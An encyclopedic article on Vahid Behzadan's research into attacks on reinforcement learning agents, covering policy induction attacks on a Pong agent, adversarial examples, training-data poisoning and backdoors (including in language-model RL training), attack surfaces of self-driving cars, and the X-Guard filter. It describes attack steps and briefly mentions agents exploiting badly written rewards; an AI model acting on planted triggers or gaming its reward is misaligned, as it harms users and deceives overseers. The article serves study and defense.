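# Vahid Behzadan on attacks against reinforcement learning and AI failures as mental disorders

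## Who is Vahid Behzadan, and how do reinforcement learning agents learn?

Vahid Behzadan is a computer scientist at the University of New Haven in Connecticut. He works on the security and safety of artificial intelligence, particularly reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as one that steers a drone or plays a video game.

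Behzadan studies how an attacker can corrupt a learning agent and how such an agent can go wrong when nobody is attacking it. The first question led to his 2017 policy induction attack, which tries to make an agent learn behavior the attacker has chosen, and to a 2018 survey of security in the field. The second led to a proposal, also from 2018, to study AI failures as psychological disorders. The survey, *The Faults in Our π\*s* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018), uses a self-driving vehicle to show why the questions need separate answers. A safety researcher wants the vehicle to learn to avoid collisions, but even if someone could prove that it had learned this, an attacker could still make it crash by tampering with its sensors.

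### Career

Behzadan took a bachelor's degree in computer and communication systems engineering at the University of Birmingham in the UK, then a master's in computer science at the University of Nevada, Reno. His first paper about attacking RL agents, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017), dates from January 2017 and lists his address as Reno. It presents the attack and tests it on a video game. His co-author, Arslan Munir, works on embedded systems and their security. By December of that year both men were at Kansas State University, where they examined whether agents can recover from such attacks in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017). Behzadan was still a doctoral candidate there when the survey came out. He and Munir wrote the paper on disorders, *A Psychopathological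 Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy, 2018), with Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville.

By the end of 2019 Behzadan had his doctorate from Kansas State and a post at New Haven. There he turned to what should happen after an AI system fails. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, called for a discipline that would collect evidence about such failures to a standard that courts accept. An investigator would have to establish, among other things, whether the failure came from malicious action, so the field involves both of his questions. Dehghantanha (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, credits the two with naming the field and still finds their outline of it useful, but notes that it predates today's large general-purpose models and covers little of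 the software around a model, where much of the evidence is now found.

Behzadan founded and directs the Secure and Assured Intelligent Learning (SAIL) lab at New Haven. In *University’s SAIL Lab Enables Researchers to Navigate Sea of Opportunities*, Chmiel (2024) reports that he describes its subject as the "science of making bad decisions", by people as well as machines. The students' projects include fault detection in medical devices, an RL-style adviser for cancer doctors, and attacks on brain-computer interfaces. In May 2025, two of his students, Nancirose Piazza and Bibek Upadhayay, became the first to earn doctorates from the university's engineering college. Piazza wrote on deception among RL agents, and Upadhayay on the safety and security of large language models.

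He also has a role in state policy, having joined Connecticut's AI working group in 2023. University of New Haven (2025) lists him among the founders of the Connecticut AI Alliance, a coalition of colleges, companies and public bodies. That March 2025 announcement calls him an assistant professor. By September, University of New Haven's *TCoE Trends* (2025), the engineering college's newsletter, listed him as an associate professor, as does the University of New Haven's *Vahid Behzadan* profile page. The profile, published by his employer, calls his early work on RL security "seminal". The 2018 survey gives a more modest account, dating the topic to two reports from early 2017, one by Behzadan and Munir and the other by Huang and colleagues.

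### Learning to play Pong

Pong is a video game version of table tennis with only two paddles and a ball. Behzadan and Munir used it for their first attack, on an agent playing against a simple computer opponent. The game is small enough to illustrate every part of RL.

At each step the agent receives a *state*, its observation of the game. Here a state is a stack of four consecutive screens, because a single screen would not show which way the ball is moving. Each screen is 80 by 80 grey pixels. The agent then picks an *action*, which is to move the paddle up, move it down or keep it still. The game returns a *reward* of +1 for winning the point, −1 for losing it and 0 while play continues. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A policy can fix one action for each state or give each action a probability.

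Researchers call this arrangement a Markov decision process and write it as (S, A, P, R), where S stands for the states, A for the actions, P for the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and R for the rewards. The agent does not know P at the start. For example, nobody programs in the fact that balls bounce off walls.

The agent's goal is to maximize its reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The sum to maximize is

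r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. A γ below 1 keeps the sum from growing without limit. Behzadan and Munir set it to 0.99. Their agent received eight screens a second, so if it acts on each of them, a point that it will win one second from now is worth about 0.92 today, and a point 100 steps away about 0.37.

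Almost every reward in Pong is zero, and this makes learning hard. When a point finally comes, which of the last fifty paddle movements earned it? Q-learning, the method behind Behzadan's early experiments, handles this by estimating a *Q-value* for every action in every state: the total future reward that the agent expects from taking that action there, with later rewards discounted as above. Once the Q-values are right, the best policy is simply to take the action with the highest one. The rule that ties them together is

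Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ max Q(s′,a′)

Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is the state that follows, and a′ is any action available in s′. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action the agent can take next.

Suppose the ball is dropping toward the lower corner and the agent's current estimate for "down" is 0.50. It moves down. The rally continues, so the reward is 0. In the new state the agent's estimates are 0.80 for "down", 0.60 for "stand" and 0.30 for "up". The rule takes the largest:

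0 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.792

The old estimate of 0.50 was therefore 0.292 too low, and the agent raises it. Nobody scored during this step, but the agent still learned from it by using its estimate of the next state. Over many rallies, these updates carry value backward from the points that the agent wins. The winning action has a value of 1, the best action one step earlier 0.99, the one before that 0.9801, and so on back to the start of the rally.

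Each estimate depends on another, so errors can spread. If the 0.80 was too high by chance, the error carries over to the estimate based on it, and because the rule always picks the maximum, it favors overestimates. The 2018 survey describes a fix called Double DQN, in which one network picks the next action and a second one estimates its value. An attacker who can alter what the agent sees in s′ can also use the dependence between estimates to alter what it learns about s.

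### What a deep Q-network adds

An agent could keep its Q-values in a table if there were only a few states, but a Pong state contains 25,600 pixel values, and no table could have a row for every combination. A *deep Q-network* (DQN) is an RL agent that estimates Q-values with a neural network. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced it in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), where it learned to play games for the Atari 2600 console from raw pixels. The network's first layers pick out visual features from the screens, and later layers turn these into one estimate per action. Training changes the network's internal weights a little at a time to shrink the squared gap between the estimate and the target from the rule. In the example above, the gap is 0.292 and its square is about 0.085.

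Unlike a table, a network can give a reasonable estimate for a position it wasn't trained on. But all its estimates share the same weights, so correcting one changes the others. Behzadan and Munir list the problems this causes and how the DQN addresses each one.

The standard training method assumes that examples are independent, but successive screens are nearly identical. A DQN therefore stores its experiences in a *replay memory*, where each entry holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. The network trains on random batches from this memory instead of on the latest few screens.

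The targets are also unstable. The agent uses the network it is correcting to compute the max Q(s′,a′) on the right-hand side of the rule, so every correction also moves the target, and the policy can swing back and forth. To remedy this, the agent computes the targets with a frozen copy of the network, called the *target network*. It keeps this copy unchanged for a fixed number of steps, then updates it with the current weights and repeats.

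Finally, the DQN clips every reward to the range from −1 to +1, because games score on different scales and large rewards can make training unstable. Pong's rewards are already within that range.

Learning is still slow. Behzadan and Munir's agent needed about 1.5 million iterations, or 16 hours on a rented Amazon machine, to win 51% of the time against its modest opponent. After two weeks it won more than 80% of the time. Mnih and colleagues used the same architecture and training procedure for every game, but a network trained on one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

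The agent must also try actions that look bad. Suppose the random weights at the start rank "stand" highest in every state. An agent that always took the top-ranked action would stand still, lose each point that needed a move, and have no experience of moving to compare with. The original DQN avoids this with a method called ε-greedy, in which the agent acts at random with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the top-ranked action. In the Pong experiment, ε began at 1, so every action was random at first, and it fell during training.

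This method works in Pong because a paddle that moves at random will sometimes hit the ball. It works poorly in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are so rare that random play seldom finds one. In *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, Hosu and Rebedea (2016) got much better results on these two games by starting the agent from positions that human players had reached. Another option is to add adjustable noise to the network's weights, which varies the agent's whole way of playing and not just single moves. Behzadan and Munir compared this with ε-greedy in their December 2017 experiments on Pong and Breakout, to see which kind of agent better resists attack.

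### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in image classifiers in 2013. Suppose a network M classifies an input C correctly. The attacker looks for a change δ, too small for a person to notice, that makes M give the wrong answer for C + δ. Random noise does this far less often, even when it is much stronger, so the direction of the change is what matters. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. Each shift has almost no effect alone, but thousands of them add up. The December 2017 experiments limited the change to 0.004 per pixel,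 which is about one grey level in 256 if brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual in such code.

Behzadan and Munir argued that DQNs should share this weakness with classifiers, since both kinds of network approximate a function and learn by much the same procedure. Pong has no answer key that gives the right move for each screen, so a DQN's output counts as wrong when the altered screen produces different Q-values from the clean one. The attack changes the agent's move when it changes which action has the highest Q-value, for example from "down" to "up". The harm depends on the moment, and one bad move hardly matters when the ball is at the far end of the court. An attacker can target an agent that has finished learning, to spoil its moves (a *test-time attack*), or one that is still learning (a *training-time attack*). In a training-time attack, the altered screens can end up in the replay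 memory and shape the policy itself.

*Transferability* is the tendency of an adversarial example made for one network to fool another, so an attacker may not need the victim's network. How widely such examples transfer is less certain than some descriptions suggest. Behzadan and Munir write in their 2018 survey that the examples *may* affect models trained on similar data, but a few lines later they write that the examples work on "most other" classifiers for the same task, whatever their training data. The weaker claim is safer to rely on. Under the 2017 hypothesis for RL, which is narrower still, an example that fools one DQN should fool other DQNs that are estimating the same Q-values, which in practice means agents learning the same game for the same rewards.

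In a *white-box attack*, the attacker can see inside the target network, including its architecture and weights. The fast gradient sign method needs this access because it calculates how the network's error changes with each pixel. Few real attackers would have this access, but Behzadan and Munir assumed it in December 2017 to study the worst case. Their attacker can read the agent's weights at any moment and alter the pixels the agent receives, but cannot change the score, the weights or the learning procedure.

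In a *black-box attack* the attacker has no such access and builds a substitute. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed the method for classifiers. The attacker observes how the target responds to various inputs, trains a replica on those observations, and crafts adversarial examples against the replica with any white-box technique, relying on transferability for them to fool the target too. The policy induction attack adapts this to an agent that is still learning. In Behzadan and Munir's version the attacker still knows what kind of input the agent takes, knows or can infer its reward function, and has an estimate of how often it refreshes its target network. The attacker can also guess at the architecture, since an agent that takes images as input probably uses the standard layers for images.

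## Can an attacker teach a learning agent the wrong policy?

An attacker who alters what an RL agent sees during training can make it play badly. Teaching it a particular policy is harder, and that was the aim of the policy induction attack that Behzadan and Munir published in January 2017. Their example was a drone that an attacker could turn into a weapon by corrupting its obstacle avoidance while it was learning, so that it collides with things on purpose. Their evidence comes from Pong, where the attacked agent lost consistently, but the experiments don't establish whether it had learned to lose or was just playing badly.

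### How the attack works

The attacker intercepts each screen from the game and changes it before the agent receives it. To do this in time, the attacker has to predict the next screen, work faster than the agent samples the game, or delay the screen. Outside a video game, the attacker might rearrange objects or shine a laser pointer at part of the scene. Each change must stay below a fixed size to avoid detection, but it can be anywhere on the screen. The attacker cannot directly change the score, the agent's weights or its learning procedure.

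Before the target starts to learn, the attacker trains a DQN on a reward of the attacker's own choosing. This produces the policy to induce. The attacker also sets up a replica of the target, with random weights. Once the target begins to play, the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Observe the current state, the agent's action, the reward and the next state.
2. Look up which action the attacker's own policy would take in that next state.
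3. Use the replica to find a small change to the next state that makes the replica rank this action highest.
4. Train the replica on the altered state and pass the same altered state to the target.

If the alteration transfers, the target also ranks the attacker's action highest. This affects the agent's next action and what it learns about the one it just took.

Take the earlier Pong example, in which the agent moved "down" with an estimate of 0.50, and the true next screen, where "down" was still the best move, gave a learning target of 0.792. Now suppose the attacker wants "up", and on the altered screen the agent's estimates are 0.35 for "down", 0.40 for "stand" and 0.55 for "up". The target becomes

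0 + 0.99 × 0.55 = 0.5445

The agent now raises its estimate for the earlier "down" by at most 0.04, when it should have moved the estimate toward a value 0.29 higher. If it wrongly values "stand" at 0.60 in that earlier state, it will keep standing still there. The agent also acts on the altered screen, so it moves up, away from the ball.

But the attacker has only partial control over this, because the attack is designed to control which action ranks highest, while the learning rule uses only that action's value. If the altered screen had produced values of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.95, "up" would still have ranked highest, but the target would have been 0.9405 and the earlier "down" would have gained *more* credit than it deserved.

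The score also works against the attacker. If the agent moves up and misses, the reward is −1. Ignoring later rallies, the target for "up" on that altered screen is then −1, and the agent lowers its estimate from 0.55 toward −1. Because the agent still receives true rewards, the attacker has to keep finding new alterations as the network changes. Behzadan and Munir argue that repeated alterations will push the learned policy toward the attacker's, but they offer no proof and leave the mathematical analysis to future work.

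### The Pong experiments

Behzadan and Munir first checked whether a DQN can be fooled. At intervals during training, they copied the agent's network, drew 100 pairs of consecutive states at random from its replay memory, and altered the second state in each pair to make the network prefer a different, randomly chosen action. They tried the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which finds the pixels that most influence the output and makes larger changes to only those. JSMA succeeded every time throughout training. FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 observations.

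Behzadan and Munir computed these alterations from the network under attack, so this was a white-box test. To see whether the alterations would transfer, they trained another network on the same replay memory and tested it on the same altered states. More than 70% of the alterations, from either method, affected this network too. The two networks had similar architectures and the same training data, which favored transfer. The attack also requires more than affecting the network, because the target has to choose the action that the attacker picked, not just any wrong one.

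The full attack then used JSMA and a replica. The attacker's reward was the game score with its sign reversed, so the attacker tried to induce a policy that loses as often as possible. The attacked agent quickly fell below the reward of an agent learning normally and kept losing for the rest of the experiment. The baseline was modest, since an agent of this design won only 51% of the time after about 1.5 million iterations of normal training.

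### A bad policy, or bad moves?

An agent that sees only altered screens can lose because it has learned a bad policy, or because the altered screens trigger bad moves from a policy that would play well on unaltered ones. Stopping the attack and letting the agent play on unaltered screens would show which, but Behzadan and Munir report no such test in the January paper.

An attacker can make a trained agent choose bad moves without changing its policy. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, February 2017) attacked agents that had finished learning. In one of its Pong examples, a trained DQN picks a good move on the clean screen but misses the ball on the altered one. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) went further, using altered frames to steer a trained Pong agent toward a goal the attacker chose.

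The choice of goal makes the January result even harder to interpret. An agent that has learned nothing also loses at Pong, so a losing streak doesn't show whether the attack induced a policy or the agent simply failed to learn. Success at a more unusual goal, such as winning while keeping the paddle in the top half of the court, would have been much better evidence of policy induction. Huang and colleagues describe the January attack as an attempt to keep the agent from learning "anything meaningful", which is a weaker aim and closer to what the experiment supports.

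Behzadan and Munir later claimed more for the attack than the original experiment showed. In their survey, *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), they write that the attacker drove the agent to an "always-losing policy", but the experiment measured only the agent's rewards while the attack was running. In the 2017 attack, the attacker has to guess the target's architecture, but in the survey they describe the attacker first as knowing it and a few paragraphs later as not knowing it. This matters because the 70% transfer figure comes from two similar networks, so it is little evidence of how well the attack works when the attacker guesses wrong.

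Huang and colleagues had broader evidence on finished agents, from four Atari games and three training methods. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel cut an agent's score by at least half. A change that small disappears when the image is stored with the usual 256 brightness levels. DQNs were more vulnerable than agents trained with the other two methods, and attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less about the target. Both teams have a claim to the first attack at test time. Huang and colleagues claim it for themselves and cite Behzadan and Munir for interfering with training, while the survey credits Behzadan and Munir. The January paper tried altered screens on fixed copies of a network, but only Huang and colleagues measured how far a finished agent's score falls.

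### When agents recover

Altering every frame would be hard for a real attacker. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) looked for ways to alter fewer. Altering every tenth frame had little effect on a trained Pong agent. Altering a similar number of frames, about 120 per episode, worked far better when they chose moments when the agent predicted it would score soon.

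In December 2017 Behzadan and Munir tested the idea on agents that were still learning. They waited until the performance of DQNs playing Pong and Breakout had nearly levelled off, then began altering each observation with a fixed probability. At 20% and 40%, the agents got steadily worse, then improved toward their earlier performance. At 80% and 100%, they did not recover within the experiment. Behzadan and Munir report no results between 40% and 80%, so the probability at which agents stop recovering could be anywhere in that range.

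This time they did test the agents on clean frames. The agents that had recovered played almost as well as unattacked ones, while those attacked at 80% and 100% still played very badly. So altered observations can do lasting damage to a policy, which the January experiment had left uncertain. But the December attack also differed from January's. It used FGSM with full access to the agent's weights, and it pushed the agent toward *any* wrong action. The result shows that an attacker can wreck a good policy, but not whether an attacker can install a chosen one.

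Behzadan and Munir use the replay memory to explain the recovery. When the attack starts, nearly all of the experience stored there is clean. Suppose the attacker alters 40% of observations and new experience has replaced 5% of the memory. Only 2% of the stored observations are altered, which averages less than one in a random training batch of 32. Once new experience has replaced the whole memory, about 13 in 32 are altered, and the agent has enough examples to learn how to act when the screen has been altered.

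That is a plausible reason for the delay before recovery, but it doesn't explain why the agents failed at 80% and 100%, since altered examples would fill the memory even faster at those levels. The heavily attacked agents may have had too few undisturbed rallies left to learn from, but the experiments don't test this. Behzadan and Munir offer the memory account only as an intuitive interpretation.

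The title *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* refers to a further result. When Behzadan and Munir attacked every frame at test time, agents trained under attack performed better than agents trained without attacks. In January they had dismissed retraining on adversarial examples as an inadequate defense, partly because a retrained network has new adversarial examples. The December result suggests that retraining helps at least against a familiar attack, since the training and the test both used FGSM with the same limit. Kos and Song also found some resistance to larger and smaller FGSM changes, but warned that other methods might still succeed.

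### Noise as a defense

The January paper also suggested varying how much an agent explores, so that an attacker could not count on it to take the induced action. Behzadan and Munir explored a related idea with *parameter-space noise*, the alternative to ε-greedy that adds noise to the network's weights. They hoped that an alteration made for a replica would transfer less well to a network whose weights keep changing.

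The results are mixed. In the December experiments, noisy agents recovered in fewer iterations, but the performance of ε-greedy agents fell less during training and was better under test-time attack in every comparison. Six months later, Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, reported the opposite at test time. Across three Atari games, attacks harmed the noisy agents' performance less, especially when the attacks were black-box. The black-box training-time attack also harmed their performance much less, and barely affected it in the game Assault.

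The 2018 paper doesn't reconcile this with the earlier finding. The two findings may not conflict, because the games were partly different and the December comparison included agents that had already trained under attack. Each game had only two models of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could also explain some of the discrepancy. The case for noise as a defense is strongest when the attacker relies on a replica, which is also when the explanation about transfer applies. The evidence is mixed when the attacker can read the weights.

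### Attacks and defenses in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work on training-time attacks concerns *backdoors*. A backdoored agent performs its task normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular pattern in its input, and then does what the attacker wants. The attack succeeds only if the agent behaves well without the trigger and badly with it, so demonstrating success now requires the clean test that was missing in January 2017. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) measured both behaviors in six environments, including simulated driving and stock trading, while corrupting less than 0.05% of the training data. They also proved that an idealized version of the attack succeeds. However, their attacker can change the agent's rewards, so the true score is not an obstacle as it was for the 2017 attacker.

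More recent attacks need less access. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, object that someone who can read and write a victim's training data has little need for a sophisticated attack. The objection also applies to the 2017 design, which requires control of everything the agent sees. The attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* only supplies a ready-made agent for the victim to train with, and this agent makes only legal moves. Corrupting 3% of the training data made the trigger work more than 90% of the time at best and cut the victim's returns by 80%.

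*Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) gives a clearer theoretical account than the 2017 one of how altered observations could teach a policy. It analyzes an agent that trains in a falsified environment, which an attacker can create by changing the agent's observations, and that learns the best policy for the wrong world. Its proofs assume an agent that builds a model of its environment and plans with it, which a DQN does not do.

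Attacks on trained agents have become more specific. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *RAT* that lowering an agent's reward is too crude a goal, and they instead steer simulated robots into behaviors that people chose. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) still uses replicas, but the attacker builds them from recordings of the task and never queries the victim.

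Defenses exist, but each covers only part of the problem. In *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) attacked a DQN in a highway simulator with FGSM, and its average reward fell from 30.63 to 5.87. Cleaning each observation in three ways and averaging the results raised the reward to 18.38. The attack had also increased the collision rate from 0.03 to 0.50, and the defense reduced it to 0.09. This defense operates at test time, and it was tested against one old attack method that was not adapted to get around it.

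For training-time attacks, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) offer a stronger defense with a mathematical guarantee in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They add calibrated noise to the updates of the network's parameters, which limits how much any small set of corrupted examples can change the result. In their experiments, the method guarantees at least half of normal performance with up to 7% of the data corrupted, compared with 0.008% for the previous best method. It covers agents that learn from a fixed dataset, unlike the Pong agent, which gathered its own experience as it played. For backdoors already in place, *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) proposes a defense based on planning ahead at test time. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still describe research on RL security as comparatively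 limited.

Researchers have also corrupted RL training for large language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a network that learns from human judgments which answers people prefer. According to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), Rando and Tramèr first showed in 2023 that an attacker can corrupt such a reward model, though the attack needed an amount of bad data that may be impractical.

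Newer attacks need far less tampering. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied training in which a program checks the model's answers to math, science and coding problems. They added 200 corrupted examples, about 2% of the data, without changing the checking program. Across five open models, the trigger then produced harmful answers 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean data. Without the trigger, the corrupted models were about as safe and as capable as the clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and an attacker would still need a way to get the examples into the developer's training set.

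## What must be protected in a learning agent, and what does Behzadan recommend?

Behzadan and Munir begin their 2018 survey by distinguishing safety research in RL, which deals with accidental harm, from security research, which deals with intentional harm. A car that learns to drive too close to others because its reward favors speed is a safety problem. In their example, a self-driving car with a provably safe policy can still crash if an attacker tampers with its sensors, because any proof of safety has to assume that the sensors are accurate.

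The survey's title, *The Faults in Our π\*s*, is a pun on the novel *The Fault in Our Stars*. RL researchers write π for a policy and π\* ("pi star") for the best possible policy.

### What an attacker can target in a self-driving car

Behzadan and Munir use the three standard goals of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a self-driving car, confidentiality means keeping its policy, its reward function and the details of its training secret. A competitor could copy a leaked policy, and an attacker could use it to plan a white-box attack. Integrity means the car learns and carries out the policy its designers intended. The policy induction attack was an attack on integrity. Availability means the car can learn and act when it needs to. An attacker could disrupt its training so that it never settles on a policy, or blind it in traffic.

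The survey identifies five places where an attacker can interfere. The environment is the easiest to reach, since anyone can put an obstacle on a road. An attacker can also interfere with the sensors, for example by dazzling the cameras with a laser.

Attackers can target the reward signal while the car is learning. Suppose the car earns one point for every meter it gets closer to its destination, as measured by GPS. If it drives 10 meters the wrong way, its reward should be −10. But if an attacker fakes the GPS signal so that the car appears to have moved 30 meters closer, the reward becomes +30, which encourages the car to repeat the mistake. An attacker who breaks into the experience memory, or replay memory, can write false records directly.

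The last target is the actuators, the parts that turn the car's decisions into movement. If the car decides to brake but the attacker makes it accelerate into a crash, its memory will record that braking led to the crash. Enough records like this could teach it not to brake. In 2018, Behzadan and Munir knew of no study of actuator attacks.

An attacker with access to one of these points won't necessarily cause lasting damage. The survey describes an experiment by Han and colleagues in which the attacker reversed the sign of up to 5% of the rewards at each training step of an agent learning to defend a computer network. The agent learned more slowly but still found the best actions given enough time.

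Corrupting the data that a system learns from is called *poisoning*, and it is harder to spot in RL than in learning from a fixed dataset. If someone slips mislabeled emails into a spam filter's training set, the mix of examples changes, and many defenses look for such a change. But an RL agent gathers its own data, and the mix changes as the agent improves. A car learning to drive may steer at random at first and record many trips into ditches, then later record mostly open road. A defense that flagged every shift in the data would raise false alarms throughout normal training.

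Delayed rewards make the problem worse, because the defender has no correct answer to compare each action with. Some agents also keep a little randomness after training, so an odd move is weak evidence of an attack.

### Training one car to hit another

Most of the attacks in the survey alter what an agent sees. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) instead trained a simulated car to crash into another one, as a test for collision avoidance systems. Tests with randomly placed obstacles can miss the situations that a particular system handles badly, whereas a trained attacker searches for them.

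At each step the attacking car received the reward

R = 200η − d

where d is its distance from the target, and η (eta) is 1 if there is a collision and 0 otherwise. At a distance of 50 it lost 50 points per step, and on contact it gained about 200. Behzadan and Munir used an RL algorithm called DDPG, because steering and braking can take any value within a range and a DQN has to choose from a short list of actions.

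They ran the test in TORCS, a car racing simulator, against two targets. One had learned to drive by RL, and the other, a driver program called Olethros, planned ahead using a model of the car's motion. The attacker needed about 470 practice episodes to learn to hit Olethros and about 890 for the RL car. Once trained, it hit Olethros after an average of 22.44 seconds and the RL car after an average of 51.31 seconds, over 100 runs.

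Behzadan and Munir conclude that the RL car was more resilient to direct collisions in this setting. That is reasonable for these two drivers, but it is weak evidence about RL and control methods in general. They also don't report the cars' speeds, and a faster car takes longer to catch regardless of how well it avoids collisions.

Their other measure, the attacker's total reward, is harder to interpret. It was higher against the RL car (15,400 versus 13,900), which they take as a sign that this car was less robust. But the total seems to depend heavily on what happens after the first impact, since the reward for a single step is at most 200 and a total of 13,900 requires at least 70 steps with a collision.

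The study also doesn't establish that either target could have avoided the crash. Even an excellent driver can't always escape a car trying to ram them. *ARC* (2021), a later study that also trains attacking cars, limits what the attacker may do so that the target can prevent every collision, and any collision counts as the target's mistake. Simulator results may also not carry over to the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes moving simulator-trained policies to real vehicles as arduous.

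In the survey, Behzadan and Munir list this attack as black-box in a table but call it white-box in the text. The study supports the black-box label, because the attacker used the distance between the cars and learned from the target's behavior without inspecting the target's network, and Olethros had no learned policy to inspect. But the attacker needed hundreds of practice runs, which a real attacker could probably get only with a copy of the target's software. The survey also cites the study as evidence that an attacker can control a car's path by rearranging obstacles. The study proposes control of the target's path as a possible goal, but its experiment covered only direct collisions.

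### Three of the eight open challenges

Behzadan and Munir end the survey with eight problems for future research:

- explaining formally why these vulnerabilities exist
- studying attacks on the environment itself and on actuators
- studying attacks on confidentiality
- designing secure reward functions
- finding ways to explore that resist attack
- correcting bad behavior during training without starting again
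- securing the safety mechanisms themselves
- learning from parallels with psychology

They wrote in 2018 that nobody had yet studied attacks on the **confidentiality** of RL agents, but researchers soon did. In *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning*, Lei, Ye and colleagues (2023) describe an attack that inferred private information about an agent's surroundings from its transition probabilities, the P in a Markov decision process. The main defenses they list are encryption, adding noise that hides individual records, and federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's raw data in one place.

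These methods mostly protect data, but a policy is harder to hide because the agent reveals it whenever it acts. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* (2026) describes an attack that uses recordings of a robot's task, and anyone could record a self-driving car in much the same way. Keeping the model's files secret therefore won't stop someone from imitating its behavior.

**Secure reward functions** matter even without an attacker, because an agent can exploit a badly written reward. In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) give the example of a network defender that can earn a high reward for keeping intruders out by locking every account, which makes the network useless. They reviewed 66 papers that apply deep RL to cybersecurity and judged that 17 modeled the security problem incorrectly and another six made minor errors. Most of these errors concerned states and transitions,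 not rewards, but a bad reward is especially easy to miss because the agent's score still looks good.

Behzadan's lab faced this problem when it trained X-Guard, a system that screens messages to and from language models for harmful content in 132 languages. In *X-Guard*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025) first trained its 3-billion-parameter safety model on labeled examples, then used RL. They worried that with RL alone, a model this small might collect reward without properly evaluating the text. The reward also had to be balanced. A well-formatted answer with at least three sentences of reasoning gets 1.25 points. The correct verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", adds 1 point, and the wrong one subtracts 0.25. Naming the type of harm adds 0.3 for correct formatting and another 0.7 for the right answer. A perfect answer therefore scores 3.25 points, but one that meets the formatting and length requirements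 and gets everything else wrong still scores 1.30.

X-Guard's verdicts were 97.20% accurate in English but only 70.38% accurate across all 132 languages. It translates other languages into English before judging them, and Upadhayay and Behzadan trace the low scores in several languages to translation failures. X-Guard did better than Llama Guard 3, an openly available moderation model about twice its size, in English and four other languages, but worse in French, Italian and Spanish. The correct answers came from a vote among AI models, so these figures measure agreement with other AI systems, not with people. The lab also tests how well language models' safeguards resist people trying to get around them.

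**Securing safety mechanisms** is a challenge because an off-switch gives someone outside the agent power over it. If a fleet operator can stop a self-driving car remotely, so can an attacker who takes over the operator's controls, perhaps while the car is on a busy highway. Behzadan and Munir suggest using methods from computer security to check who is giving a command and whether they are allowed to give it. However, every extra check could delay a genuine emergency stop.

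X-Guard addresses only part of this challenge, since it makes a safeguard harder to bypass without making it harder to misuse. For example, an attacker who could make a filter like X-Guard flag harmless messages in one language might prevent that language's speakers from using a service.

### Costs, weapons and AGI

Behzadan sees more physical risk in RL than in classification. A classifier that mislabels a photo does no physical harm until someone or something acts on the label, while an RL agent that controls a car acts on its own mistakes. The difference is smaller when a classifier is part of the car's control system.

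Behzadan doesn't expect defenses to stop every attack, and says the aim is to make attacks unprofitable. If an attack would gain the attacker $10,000 and has a one in five chance of working, it is worth $2,000 on average, so a defense that raises its cost above $2,000 removes the financial motive. He and Munir reasoned similarly in the collision study, where they proposed measuring damage to the attacking car because a costlier attack is less of a threat. But this approach won't deter attackers who don't care about money, such as a hostile government.

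Behzadan also wants engineers to have security training and common metrics. According to the survey, researchers measure robustness in so many ways that their results are hard to compare. Behzadan and Munir built RLAttack, a tool that connects RL agents to a widely used library of adversarial attacks, to make experiments easier to standardize. Comparison is still difficult in the neighboring field of RL for cybersecurity, where McFadden and colleagues found that 39 of the 66 papers did not fully define the agent's task.

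Behzadan coordinates a master's program in AI that the University of New Haven planned to open in spring 2026. Truesdale (2025), in *University of New Haven Launches New Online and On-Ground Master's*, quotes him as saying that every course includes safety and security. He also expected it to become "more and more important" to verify that AI systems are trustworthy and robust.

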